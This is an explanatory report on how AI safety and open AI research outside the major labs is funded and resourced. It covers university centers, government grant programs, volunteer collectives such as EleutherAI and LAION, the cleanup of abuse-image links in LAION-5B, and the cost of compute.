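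So a company can't buy exclusive results this way, but at some centers it can influence which work goes ahead. Stanford's institute for "human-centered" AI, HAI, sold members $85,000 "research tokens" to spend on projects matching their "priorities and corporate agendas" (Stanford HAI, 2022). The Stanford AI Lab charges the same for an extra token, but the program's director decides how to use the money. Companies also want recruits. HAI offers founding members more visibility among students along with tailored projects, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, recommends the program (Stanford HAI, *HAI Founding Members Program*, 2025).

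Tenure makes it very hard for a university to dismiss a professor over an unwelcome finding, but it doesn't guarantee students, engineers or chips, and the junior researchers who do much of the work don't have it. Leading American universities normally refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto publication, though they may allow a delay of a month or two for the sponsor to check for confidential information or file a patent. Stanford says it can turn down a gift if the donor's restrictions could compromise research independence, according to The Stanford Daily's *Report finds that Stanford received $2.2 billion in foreign gifts and contracts*. These rules protect research already under way, but they don't fund studies that no sponsor wants or require anyone to renew a grant.

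### Stanford, Montreal and Berkeley

Stanford HAI took in $36.2m in its 2025 financial year. "Gifts and other income" made up 83.5% of that, endowment payouts 13% and sponsored research 4%. The endowment payouts cover about seven weeks of its spending each year. Stanford University as a whole expects 16% of its 2025–26 funds to come from sponsored research and 7% from gifts it can spend right away. HAI therefore depends much more on donors than an ordinary department does, and much less on which topics an agency chooses to fund.

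The accounts don't separate individuals from companies within the 83.5%, so a reader can't work out how much the technology industry gives. Some ties to the industry are visible, though. HAI's largest research grants, worth $3m in 2025, are named after Michelle Yee and her husband Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who was an early backer of OpenAI and has served on Microsoft's board. Fei-Fei Li, one of HAI's directors, also founded the AI company World Labs. HAI passes much of its income on to researchers elsewhere at Stanford, who may have no direct contact with the donors.

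Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, brings together researchers from several Quebec universities. Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* reports income of 57.2m Canadian dollars (C$) from government grants, industry contracts, rent and other sources. Public bodies supplied at least C$21.2m, according to a July 2025 federal registration that appears in the Investigative Journalism Foundation's *Mila*. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which runs the country's program of publicly funded AI chairs, gave C$7.9m, Quebec's economy ministry C$7.2m and the federal industry department C$5.9m. The C$21.2m would be 37% of Mila's income if both figures cover the same year, which they may not.

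Mila also works with companies. It has 176 partner organizations, and more than 100 of its students did industry internships that year. Losing Quebec's support would be more serious than losing one partner's contract, because few other funders pay for an institute's general running costs on that scale.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) began with a single large donor, Open Philanthropy. Stuart Russell, who leads the center, already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5m over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had also applied to NSF for roughly $7m to $10m over ten years. Open Philanthropy gave $5.56m over five years without waiting for NSF's decision, which was months away. It knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial money soon.

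A renewal worth $11.96m over another five years followed in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. By June 2022, CHAI had received over $17.1m from Open Philanthropy, nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and just over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of the three funders' combined total.

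CHAI also gets help from an outside charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which can hire people without going through the university. In 2017 the charity was hiring contractors and part-time staff for CHAI, and a later $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, CHAI's main donor, paid for interns' stipends, software and computing. The charity made CHAI less dependent on Berkeley's administration but did not reduce its dependence on Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding CHAI, Russell would have kept his professorship, but many of the interns and students would have needed other support.

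### The Grey Hoodie study

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known attempt to count technology companies' ties to AI professors, is now more than six years old. It was named after Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's covert effort to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

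They recorded whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from one of the companies. A broader measure also included company funding during graduate school or a postdoc, and any past work for a company, including internships and consulting. They counted anyone with at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015 as an ethics researcher.

| Group | Professors | Had direct company funding | Had any financial tie |
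|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Works on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Has published on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out professors whose websites had too little information, who made up 44% of the sample for direct funding. If none of them had taken company money, the overall figure would be 29%, and if all of them had, it would be 73%. The method also counts a small award from a decade earlier the same as a large current grant.

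The 97% figure attracted attention because it concerned the people who study how AI companies affect society. Ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI researchers to have had direct company funding. They were somewhat more likely to have a tie of any kind, but the gap amounts to about three people in a group of 33. The numbers show that company money had become normal across AI research, and there is little evidence in them that companies were singling out their critics.

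The study also didn't test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that they couldn't show any intent to influence research, but argued that funding could influence it without intent, because professors who must raise money tend to pick questions that the available funders like. Their example was Toronto's Vector Institute, which got about a third of its funding from industry and had stayed largely quiet about ethical issues involving its funders. They added that the funding was not necessarily the reason.

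Some early readers of Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison between technology and tobacco funding objected that peer review would catch biased work. Abdalla and Abdalla answered that medicine had peer review too, and public health researchers still decided it wasn't enough protection against tobacco money. They admitted that the comparison is weaker in other respects. Cigarettes kill their users, while the effects of AI are mixed and harder to measure. Litigation also forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, which showed that lawyers had refused to fund proposals acknowledging that nicotine is addictive. Nothing on that scale has been revealed about technology companies' grants to universities. Researchers who want to examine a company's systems also often need its permission, so some have ties to the company because they do critical work.

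The survey predates Anthropic, which started in 2021. It would also miss much of today's support, because free use of models and cloud computing rarely appears on a CV. Industry money now also often comes through pooled funds. The AI Safety Fund, run by the labs' Frontier Model Forum, gave more than $5m to 11 recipients in one round, including the California Institute of Technology, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A professor with such a grant has ties to several labs but little obligation to any one of them.

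### American public money

Government grants are the main alternative to these sources, and in the United States they have become less dependable. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) from about $9.06bn to $3.9bn, a 57% cut. Congress refused, and in January 2026 it gave the agency $8.75bn, a cut of about 3%. For most of a year, professors had to decide how many doctoral students to admit without knowing which figure would apply. Congress sets NSF's budget one year at a time, although a doctoral student takes five or six years to finish.

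Some subjects can lose funding even when the total is stable. In April 2025 NSF began canceling grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including some for work on diversity and misinformation. It canceled more than a thousand, though courts later made it restore some. Researchers studying AI-generated propaganda or bias in AI systems had more reason to worry than those studying how to make models reliable.

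AI Forge, a joint program of DARPA and NSF, funds research on AI reliability and works closely with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to), and robustness against deliberate attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the public spending on the grounds that many of the problems that matter most for national security have no immediate commercial use, so private industry has mostly left them alone.

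The AI Forge program plans awards of $750,000 to $3m or more for projects lasting up to a year, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. DARPA (2026) also promises university researchers access to computing power and models at the scale frontier labs use, which most of them could not afford. According to Granted AI (2026), a company that helps people find grants, only universities can apply, a nonprofit will run the program, and grantees must share their intellectual property openly.

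Eight frontier AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the military and intelligence agencies helped write the list of research problems. There is good reason to consult the companies, because their engineers know which problems remain unsolved, including those their employers have no commercial reason to work on. But this gives the companies, which will also supply models to the researchers, some influence over the questions before any professor applies. Such a list will probably include how to make AI dependable enough for soldiers to use, but is less likely to include whether soldiers should use it at all or whether the companies describe their products honestly.

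The one-year limit is awkward for universities. It suits a team that already has engineers and can start quickly, but a professor who wants to train new people would have to admit students for five years with funding for only one.

### Who picks the Alignment Project's grants?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and does its own research. Its Alignment Project funds researchers, mostly outside the labs, to work on making AI systems behave as people intend. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27m to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1m. The money comes from governments, philanthropists and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

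OpenAI gave £5.6m, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). That is about a fifth of the total, enough for roughly 12 average projects. The other companies' amounts are not public.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and chose in stages:

1. It judged each short application on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101.
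2. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a "Research Sponsor", as UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) sets out. AISI's team helped them to improve their plans and budgets.
3. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and UK AISI announced the first 60 winners in February 2026.

The companies have no formal part in choosing projects. OpenAI said that its money would increase the number of vetted projects and would not affect which ones AISI picked, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Pooling the money also helps protect researchers, because a company that disliked one professor's findings would have to leave the whole fund to stop supporting that professor.

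Labs could also influence the fund less directly. UK AISI lists seven expert advisers who guide the fund's research focus, including Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Both are respected researchers, and advising on direction is different from scoring applications. A more basic problem is that AISI depends on the same companies for access to their models. It advertises its "priority access to top models" to recruits, but it can't require a lab to provide it. Nothing suggests that this has affected a grant, but it gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with its donors. The fund's topic makes that easy, since the labs would benefit from better alignment methods and could use them directly in their products.

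AISI was less involved in choosing projects for an earlier program, which gave 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting society and infrastructure against AI risks. The UK's national research funder ran the selection. According to UK AISI, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. The Alignment Project's method probably produces better proposals, because applicants work with specialists before the final review, but the specialists who help shape a project work for the body that funds it.

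Many researchers may have had only one chance to apply to the fund. In February 2026 ministers promised a second round for that summer. By August, according to the project's website, AISI was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### What governments want for their money

Governments usually fund AI research for practical benefits as well as knowledge. When OpenAI's contribution was announced, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". DARPA's *AI Forge* also gives faster adoption by industry and federal agencies as a reason for the program. Under Canada's agreement with Mila, listed in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, partner organizations' employees are expected to become better able to "develop,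 adopt, use or commercialize" AI. Quebec is giving Mila another C$36m partly to keep the province's reputation as a leader in AI research, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research*.

Researchers can do excellent work with money from a government that wants people to use AI, because that government also has good reasons to want AI that works. But its goal of wider use conflicts with research that suggests people should use a system less, or that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. A minister who has promised jobs and shorter hospital waits from AI would find it hard to announce such results.

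Priorities can also change with a new government or a new minister. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and told the center to evaluate both foreign and American AI systems.

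Public funding for technical safety research continued after Britain and the United States renamed their AI institutes. The Alignment Project opened five months after the British renaming, and AI Forge began a year after the American one. Research on discrimination and other everyday harms became a lower priority because it no longer fitted either institute's stated purpose. A professor can present a study of why a model gives unreliable answers as safety research one year and security research the next, but this is harder to do with a study of whether the model treats Black job applicants fairly.

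### Chinese universities

Most AI safety research in China happens at universities. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that follows the field, identified 28 key research groups in July 2026, 20 of them at universities. Chinese researchers published 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, contributed to about one paper in ten.

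Much less is known about who pays. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". National statistics aren't detailed enough to check this. Chinese charities received an estimated 151bn yuan in 2023, about 77% of it from companies, and 14.6bn yuan went to scientific research, but nobody has separated out how much went to AI safety.

Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must then handle the money for each temporary project. Some foreign money may still be reaching researchers there, since Manifund lists China as one of the places where the Astralis Foundation supports work. Since 2023, China's charity law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. A researcher who wants to study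 AI safety full-time in China therefore has good reason to join a university or a state-backed institute, where a salary is more secure but public criticism of official policy carries more risk.

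## How do volunteer research collectives run and pay for themselves?

Some AI researchers work without a salary, grant or institution. They meet on chat servers, divide up the tasks and publish as a collective. Volunteers can write code, gather text and analyze results for free, but training a large model takes many chips running together for weeks or months. Few volunteers can pay for that, so a collective needs a sponsor to train one. The sponsor's support largely determines how big a model the volunteers can attempt, and when.

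EleutherAI became known for open language models, and LAION for very large image datasets. BigScience built a multilingual model on a French public supercomputer. Masakhane works on African languages. Cohere Labs also relies on volunteers, but a company runs it.

| Group | How it began | Who can join | Who decides | Who gets credit | Main compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Chat server, 2020 | Anyone | Project leaders, and since 2023 staff and a board | Each project's contributors | Google, CoreWeave, Stability AI |
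| BigScience | Research workshop, 2021 | Researchers who registered | Organizers and working groups | Hundreds of coauthors | French public supercomputer |
| LAION | Chat server, 2021 | Anyone, though some channels are private | A German association | Each project's contributors | Stability AI, German public supercomputers |
| Masakhane | African conference, 2019 | Anyone | Project leaders | All contributors, sometimes in random order | Free online notebooks |
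| Cohere Labs | Company research arm, 2022 | People who apply | Cohere | Staff and volunteers | Cohere |

### EleutherAI and its sponsors

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the most capable language model, but did not release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao then started a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted to build an open equivalent. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. The group, also called EleutherAI, had no formal membership, and nearly all its discussions were public. Someone with an idea usually ran a few experiments alone, recruited volunteers if others were interested, and then asked for time on the collective's shared chips.

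Google supplied the first chips, which Leahy could still use for free because of an earlier project. The group used them to train GPT-Neo, a model with up to 2.7 billion parameters (weights).

In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave offered EleutherAI free use of enough chips to train a model on the scale of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. The volunteers had already planned to do the last two. CoreWeave wanted an open model because it hoped to break what EleutherAI called Microsoft's monopoly.

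Then a global chip shortage delayed the hardware. The volunteers had code that could train a model of GPT-3's size, but they spent much of 2021 waiting for chips to run it on. Meanwhile, they trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on spare Google chips. CoreWeave's cluster was ready late that year. It had 96 chips, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), and the volunteers used it to train a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

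They could not match GPT-3 on that cluster because training a model of its size would have taken roughly eleven months of continuous running. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At the speed Black and colleagues measured, the cluster's 96 chips together performed about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

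The shortage of compute also affected the quality of the research. Black and colleagues didn't have enough to search for the best training settings at full size, so they estimated them from OpenAI's published ones. They also found a coding mistake too late to restart, although smaller experiments suggested that it did no harm. The volunteers caused some problems themselves by forgetting to plan enough storage for saved copies of the model, and the run crashed more than once when the disk filled up.

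Besides thanks, CoreWeave got a small privilege, a week's head start in offering the model to customers. On 2 February 2022, it announced the model together with GooseAI, a service that let customers use the model over the internet (CoreWeave, 2022). CoreWeave kept its agreement on openness, and the public could download the weights a week later (EleutherAI, 2022).

The collective nearly fell apart after this success. In an account of its second year, EleutherAI described an "identity crisis" from April to July 2022. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, an alignment company. Gao and Ben Wang, who had worked on GPT-J, joined OpenAI. Most of the people with image-generation experience went to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and their research gradually moved off the server. EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then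 asking them to work for free. The change of leadership was informal. In a farewell message that EleutherAI published, Leahy wrote of handing "full control and responsibility" to "my trusted friends".

Stability AI also helped EleutherAI recover by supplying the compute to train Pythia, a set of models for studying how a model changes during training (*Pythia*, 2023, acknowledgments). The largest Pythia model was smaller than the 20-billion-parameter model, but the research question now mattered more than the number of chips. Other groups were releasing bigger models, so EleutherAI could concentrate on studying them. Sponsors therefore had the most influence over EleutherAI's plans while it was trying to match GPT-3.

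In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit, with more than twenty regular contributors working full-time on research. Its backers included Stability AI, CoreWeave, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the design company Canva, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Its director, Stella Biderman, told a US Senate forum in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that it also shared a grant of time on the government's largest supercomputer with Mila and LAION. By then EleutherAI had several possible sources of compute, which made it less vulnerable when Stability AI ran into financial trouble and Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024.

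EleutherAI had an annual budget of under $3m in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). A prominent venture capitalist had offered to raise $100m if it gave up its charitable status, but Stella Biderman, its executive director, declined. Foundations still asked her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?", referring to OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit origins.

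One of those foundations, Open Philanthropy, recommended a restricted grant of $2.64m over four years for the researcher Nora Belrose to study what happens inside models and to hire others. Spread evenly, the grant comes to about $660,000 a year, more than a fifth of a $3m budget.

### BigScience and its public supercomputer

BigScience had a sponsor for its main model from the start. Hugging Face organized it in 2021 as a year-long workshop, and French public bodies provided free computing time on Jean Zay, a state supercomputer near Paris. More than 1,200 people registered, and they formed 30 working groups, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Some groups chose the model's design or kept the training run going, while others dealt with law, bias or the project's carbon footprint (*BigScience*, 2022). Participants could join several groups. They talked on an invitation-only Slack server, which made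 BigScience less public than EleutherAI.

Volunteers influenced the result most through the choice of languages. The organizers began with some widely spoken ones, then let any group of three or more fluent participants add another if they agreed to find sources and help process the text. BLOOM, the finished model, covers 46 languages, including Basque and Yoruba, but not Russian, German or Japanese. The project's ethical charter, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, had set an immediate goal of covering the 20 most spoken languages. The gaps probably reflect both who volunteered and how much good text was available.

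BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as EleutherAI's largest model, and came out only five months later. Biderman and other EleutherAI members worked on BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, so a lack of skill can't explain much of the difference. BigScience had 384 chips on Jean Zay for about three and a half months, while EleutherAI had 96 from CoreWeave. Jean Zay's chips were also a newer version with more memory.

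BigScience tried to settle questions of responsibility before releasing anything. Its charter stated shared values such as openness and diversity, but had no legal force. The license for its language model, BLOOM, let anyone download the model but forbade certain uses, including medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who distributes a modified version must include the same restrictions. These are hard to enforce because BigScience never incorporated and has no permanent staff to look for violations.

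The workshop ended in 2022, as planned. People can still download BLOOM in 2026, but BigScience has no continuing budget or research program. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow then organized a similar collaboration on models that write code.

### Masakhane's smaller models

Masakhane avoided the need for a large sponsor by working on small models. African researchers founded it in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine learning conference, to build translation systems for languages that technology companies had mostly ignored. A volunteer could train a basic model in a free online notebook from Google. Members depended on Google to keep offering the notebooks, but they did not have to wait for anyone to approve a project or provide a computing cluster.

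The scarce resource was people who knew the languages. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) lists coauthors from African universities, Google, South Africa's Parliament and a dental college in Nigeria. Within about two years the community had covered more than 38 African languages, according to *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021), an outside survey.

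Masakhane also changed how researchers share credit. *Masakhane* (2020) lists its authors in random order after the symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic and stands for the whole community. This recognizes the translators and organizers who make a project possible, but employers can't tell from the author list who did what.

Masakhane relied on outside data and funding even though its computing costs were low. Much of its early training text came from a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, which its host site later withdrew over copyright. Larger datasets also required paying people to record, translate or label text. The Lacuna Fund, which draws on foundation, corporate and government money, paid for several of these datasets.

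In 2025 Google gave $3m to the Masakhane African Languages Hub, a newer body that funds datasets and tools. The Gates Foundation and the Canadian and British governments also support it. Volunteers can still start small projects by themselves, but the Hub's staff and funders now help decide which languages receive substantial funding.

### A company's version

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, set up a research arm in 2022 and renamed it Cohere Labs in 2025. People apply to join its open science community, where they can attend talks and work on projects with staff. For its Aya project, about 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries helped write and check training examples in dozens of languages. Cohere staff trained the model, and many contributors became coauthors.

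Cohere pays Aya's organizers and provides the compute, which removes much of the uncertainty that EleutherAI faced but leaves the most important decisions with Cohere. The first Aya model's license allowed commercial use, but the licenses for the later Aya 23 and Aya Expanse did not. Volunteers who disliked the change could keep using the first model and dataset, but they had no vote on the later terms and no comparable computing cluster of their own.

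Cohere Labs was still releasing models in 2026, including the Tiny Aya family, whose models are small enough to run on a laptop. If Cohere closed the community, its members could quickly move their conversations to another server, but replacing the company's staff and chips would be much harder.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg, gathered volunteers on Discord in 2021 to build an open version of the image collections that companies kept private. The group registered LAION as a German association, and Mostaque of Stability AI helped pay for computing. LAION's best-known dataset lists 5.85 billion links to online images with captions, according to *LAION-5B* (2022). Stability AI used part of it to train Stable Diffusion.

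In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online abuse, revealed that the dataset included links to known images of child sexual abuse. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* put the number of known images in the hundreds, and Thiel found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images.

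LAION could withdraw its own copies, and did so the same day. It could only urge other people to delete theirs. It also couldn't safely inspect the suspicious images, because viewing or holding them can be a crime. The repair therefore depended on child protection groups, which keep lists of hashes, short codes that identify a file without showing it. LAION (2024) gave this timeline:

- **19 December 2023:** LAION took down the dataset and the versions derived from it that it knew about.
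- **20–22 February 2024:** Thiel sent technical details and a first set of hashes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, sent 1.5 million hashes, which produced 11 matches.
- **20 March:** The Canadian Centre for Child Protection sent 14 million hashes, which produced 1,129 matches.
- **26 March:** A longer British list raised that charity's matches to 18.
- **24 April:** Further hashes from Thiel produced 1,714 matches, many of them overlapping with the others.
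- **30 August:** LAION released a cleaned dataset, more than eight months after the takedown.

LAION removed 2,236 links in all, many of which were probably already dead. Before Thiel's report became public, LAION had been working only with the British charity, and it cited that work in its first response (LAION, 2023). The charity's lists identified fewer than 1% of the removed links, so one expert partner was not enough. Luckily, LAION had stored hashes for its images in early 2023, after security researchers warned that attackers could swap the files behind the links, and it could now compare those hashes with the new lists.

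LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Thiel had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since earlier notice might have let LAION remove the links before publication drew attention to them. But LAION had known that its filters were imperfect when its volunteers released the dataset. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that someone had answered a question on Discord about illegal material by saying that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

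The new version is harder to get because users must give their affiliation and consent to handling disturbing content. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that its filters flagged as risky, and offers a stricter version that omits about 176 million. These changes can't fix models already trained on the old data or recall copies that people had already downloaded.

The dataset also contained private photographs, including pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Human Rights Watch had reported 399 links by May, according to LAION's timeline. LAION said that only some of them exposed private information, but it removed every match as a precaution. The families had probably never heard of LAION or had a chance to object on its Discord server.

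### Where open models come from now

When EleutherAI released its 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022, it was the largest language model anyone could freely download. By the end of that year, it was tied for sixth largest. Companies now release most of the strongest open models, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek in the lead. They usually publish the weights but not the training data, so outside researchers cannot check what a model learned from.

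The collectives still matter more for data and research tools. EleutherAI maintains widely used software for testing models and helped build the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. EleutherAI's first large dataset, the Pile, included pirated books, which a Danish anti-piracy group got the hosting site to remove in 2023. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the new dataset, has 27 authors, nine of whom give EleutherAI as an affiliation. Others come from Hugging Face, Ai2, universities and a US national laboratory.

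EleutherAI now looks more like a small institute that is open to outsiders than a volunteer group. It reports 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It runs a summer research program and is working with FAR.AI on safeguards for open models. Its server is still public, but the organization asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to watch. In 2022, by contrast, Phang and colleagues described newcomers with little computing background who were leading projects within weeks.

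LAION has moved into voice assistants and software that recognizes emotions, including work with the chipmaker Intel in 2025. It still relies on volunteers, donated computing and public supercomputers.

### Does openness protect a collective from capture?

Supporters of open research can point out that Thiel was able to examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it, whereas outsiders have no comparable way to search the image collections that companies keep private. Openness also makes it hard for a sponsor to suppress finished work. CoreWeave, for example, could not have taken back the copies of EleutherAI's model on researchers' computers if it had disliked something they found in it.

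Open discussion gives some protection earlier in a project, because members can notice when a plan suddenly changes. But leaders and sponsors may still talk privately, and a sponsor never has to explain why it didn't offer chips for other work. Publishing ideas early also lets a richer laboratory finish them first. Phang and colleagues called this a significant concern but thought openness was worth the risk.

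EleutherAI's crisis in 2022 showed another weakness. Companies weakened the collective by hiring its unpaid leaders, without changing any of its findings. There is no sign that they meant to weaken it, and many of those who left continued to do good research. But a collective whose members are tired and also have day jobs will struggle to sustain research that no employer wants to fund.

Members who leave a volunteer collective can take the code with them, but a sponsor's offer of support usually stays with the people who negotiated it. Informal leadership makes this worse because no one is formally responsible for the agreement. A registered nonprofit can at least give its board that responsibility, and salaries give researchers a reason to stay, but someone has to fund the payroll every month.

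Independence from a sponsor can also protect a collective legally. German copyright law lets research organizations copy material for data analysis, unless a company has decisive influence over them and preferential access to the results. A photographer whose picture appeared in LAION's data sued, arguing that Stability AI, which had funded LAION, had that kind of influence. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that the exemption covered LAION despite the funding, partly because the photographer had not proved that claim.

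## Where do outside researchers get computing power?

Outside researchers rent chips by the hour, wait for time on university or government machines, or use a company's chips for free. Few need as many chips as the volunteers who tried to match GPT-3. Most study or adapt a model that someone else trained, which can cost very little. Training a model from scratch can cost from a few thousand dollars to more than almost any nonprofit could raise.

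### What an experiment costs

The estimate for GPT-3 rested on a rule of about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes two of the six, and working out how to adjust it takes the other four. For 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still the usual reference for rental prices, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run job. That is roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The run would take about 58,000 GPU-hours, or $120,000 to $175,000 at $2 to $3 an hour.

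Those prices are now at the low end. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for actual deals in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. The same run would cost about $160,000 at the first price, $206,000 at the second, and $400,000 at Amazon's on-demand rate of $6.88, which IntuitionLabs lists. Prices fell in 2025 but have since risen at several providers. Runpod, a smaller cloud company, raised its rate from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October 2026.

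| Work | Operations | H100 GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a 7-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | $8 |
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter model with 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 290 | $800 |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 58,000 | $160,000 |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $12m |
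| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $190m |

The run in the last row costs about 1,200 times as much as the 7-billion-parameter run and is the size at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply. Small jobs tend to use chips less efficiently, so the cost figures in the top two rows are probably a little low.

The formula can be checked against a recent release. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small models that the institute published on 30 November 2026. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, which implies 8.5 × 10²² operations, almost the same as the example above. Training took about a week on 128 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or some 21,500 GPU-hours. Renting the chips would have cost about $233,000 at $10.85 per GPU-hour, the price reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300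 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Each B300 did nearly three times as much work per hour as the H100 in the example, but at about four times the price. The smallest Olmicro model needed eight chips for about a day, which would cost around $2,100.

These costs cover a single successful run. Researchers first have to test designs, data mixtures and settings, and Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that this exploration takes 82% of the total effort in some cases. If the final run accounts for the other 18%, a model whose final run costs $160,000 needs about $890,000 of computing in total, excluding salaries.

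Querying a finished model is usually far cheaper than training one, but the price varies widely by model. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news digest, lists $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A survey of 10,000 questions with 500-token answers would cost $22 on GLM-5.2 and $250 on Claude, plus a charge for processing the questions. Agents use many more tokens. A study that gives an agent 1,000 long tasks, each producing a million tokens, would cost $4,400 on GLM-5.2 and $50,000 on Claude, which is nearly a third of the price of training the 7-billion-parameter model.

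### Renting, queuing and applying

| Source | Size | Wait | Who chooses | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Whatever the budget allows | Minutes for one chip, much longer for a cluster | No one | Payment, sometimes in advance |
| University cluster | Often a few hundred shared chips | Hours to weeks | The university's scheduling rules | Affiliation, limits on each job |
| NAIRR pilot (US) | Projects of up to a year | Weeks to months | Reviewers | American institution, open research |
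| AI Research Resource (UK) | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours on the entry route | Weeks for small awards | The national research funder | UK-based team |
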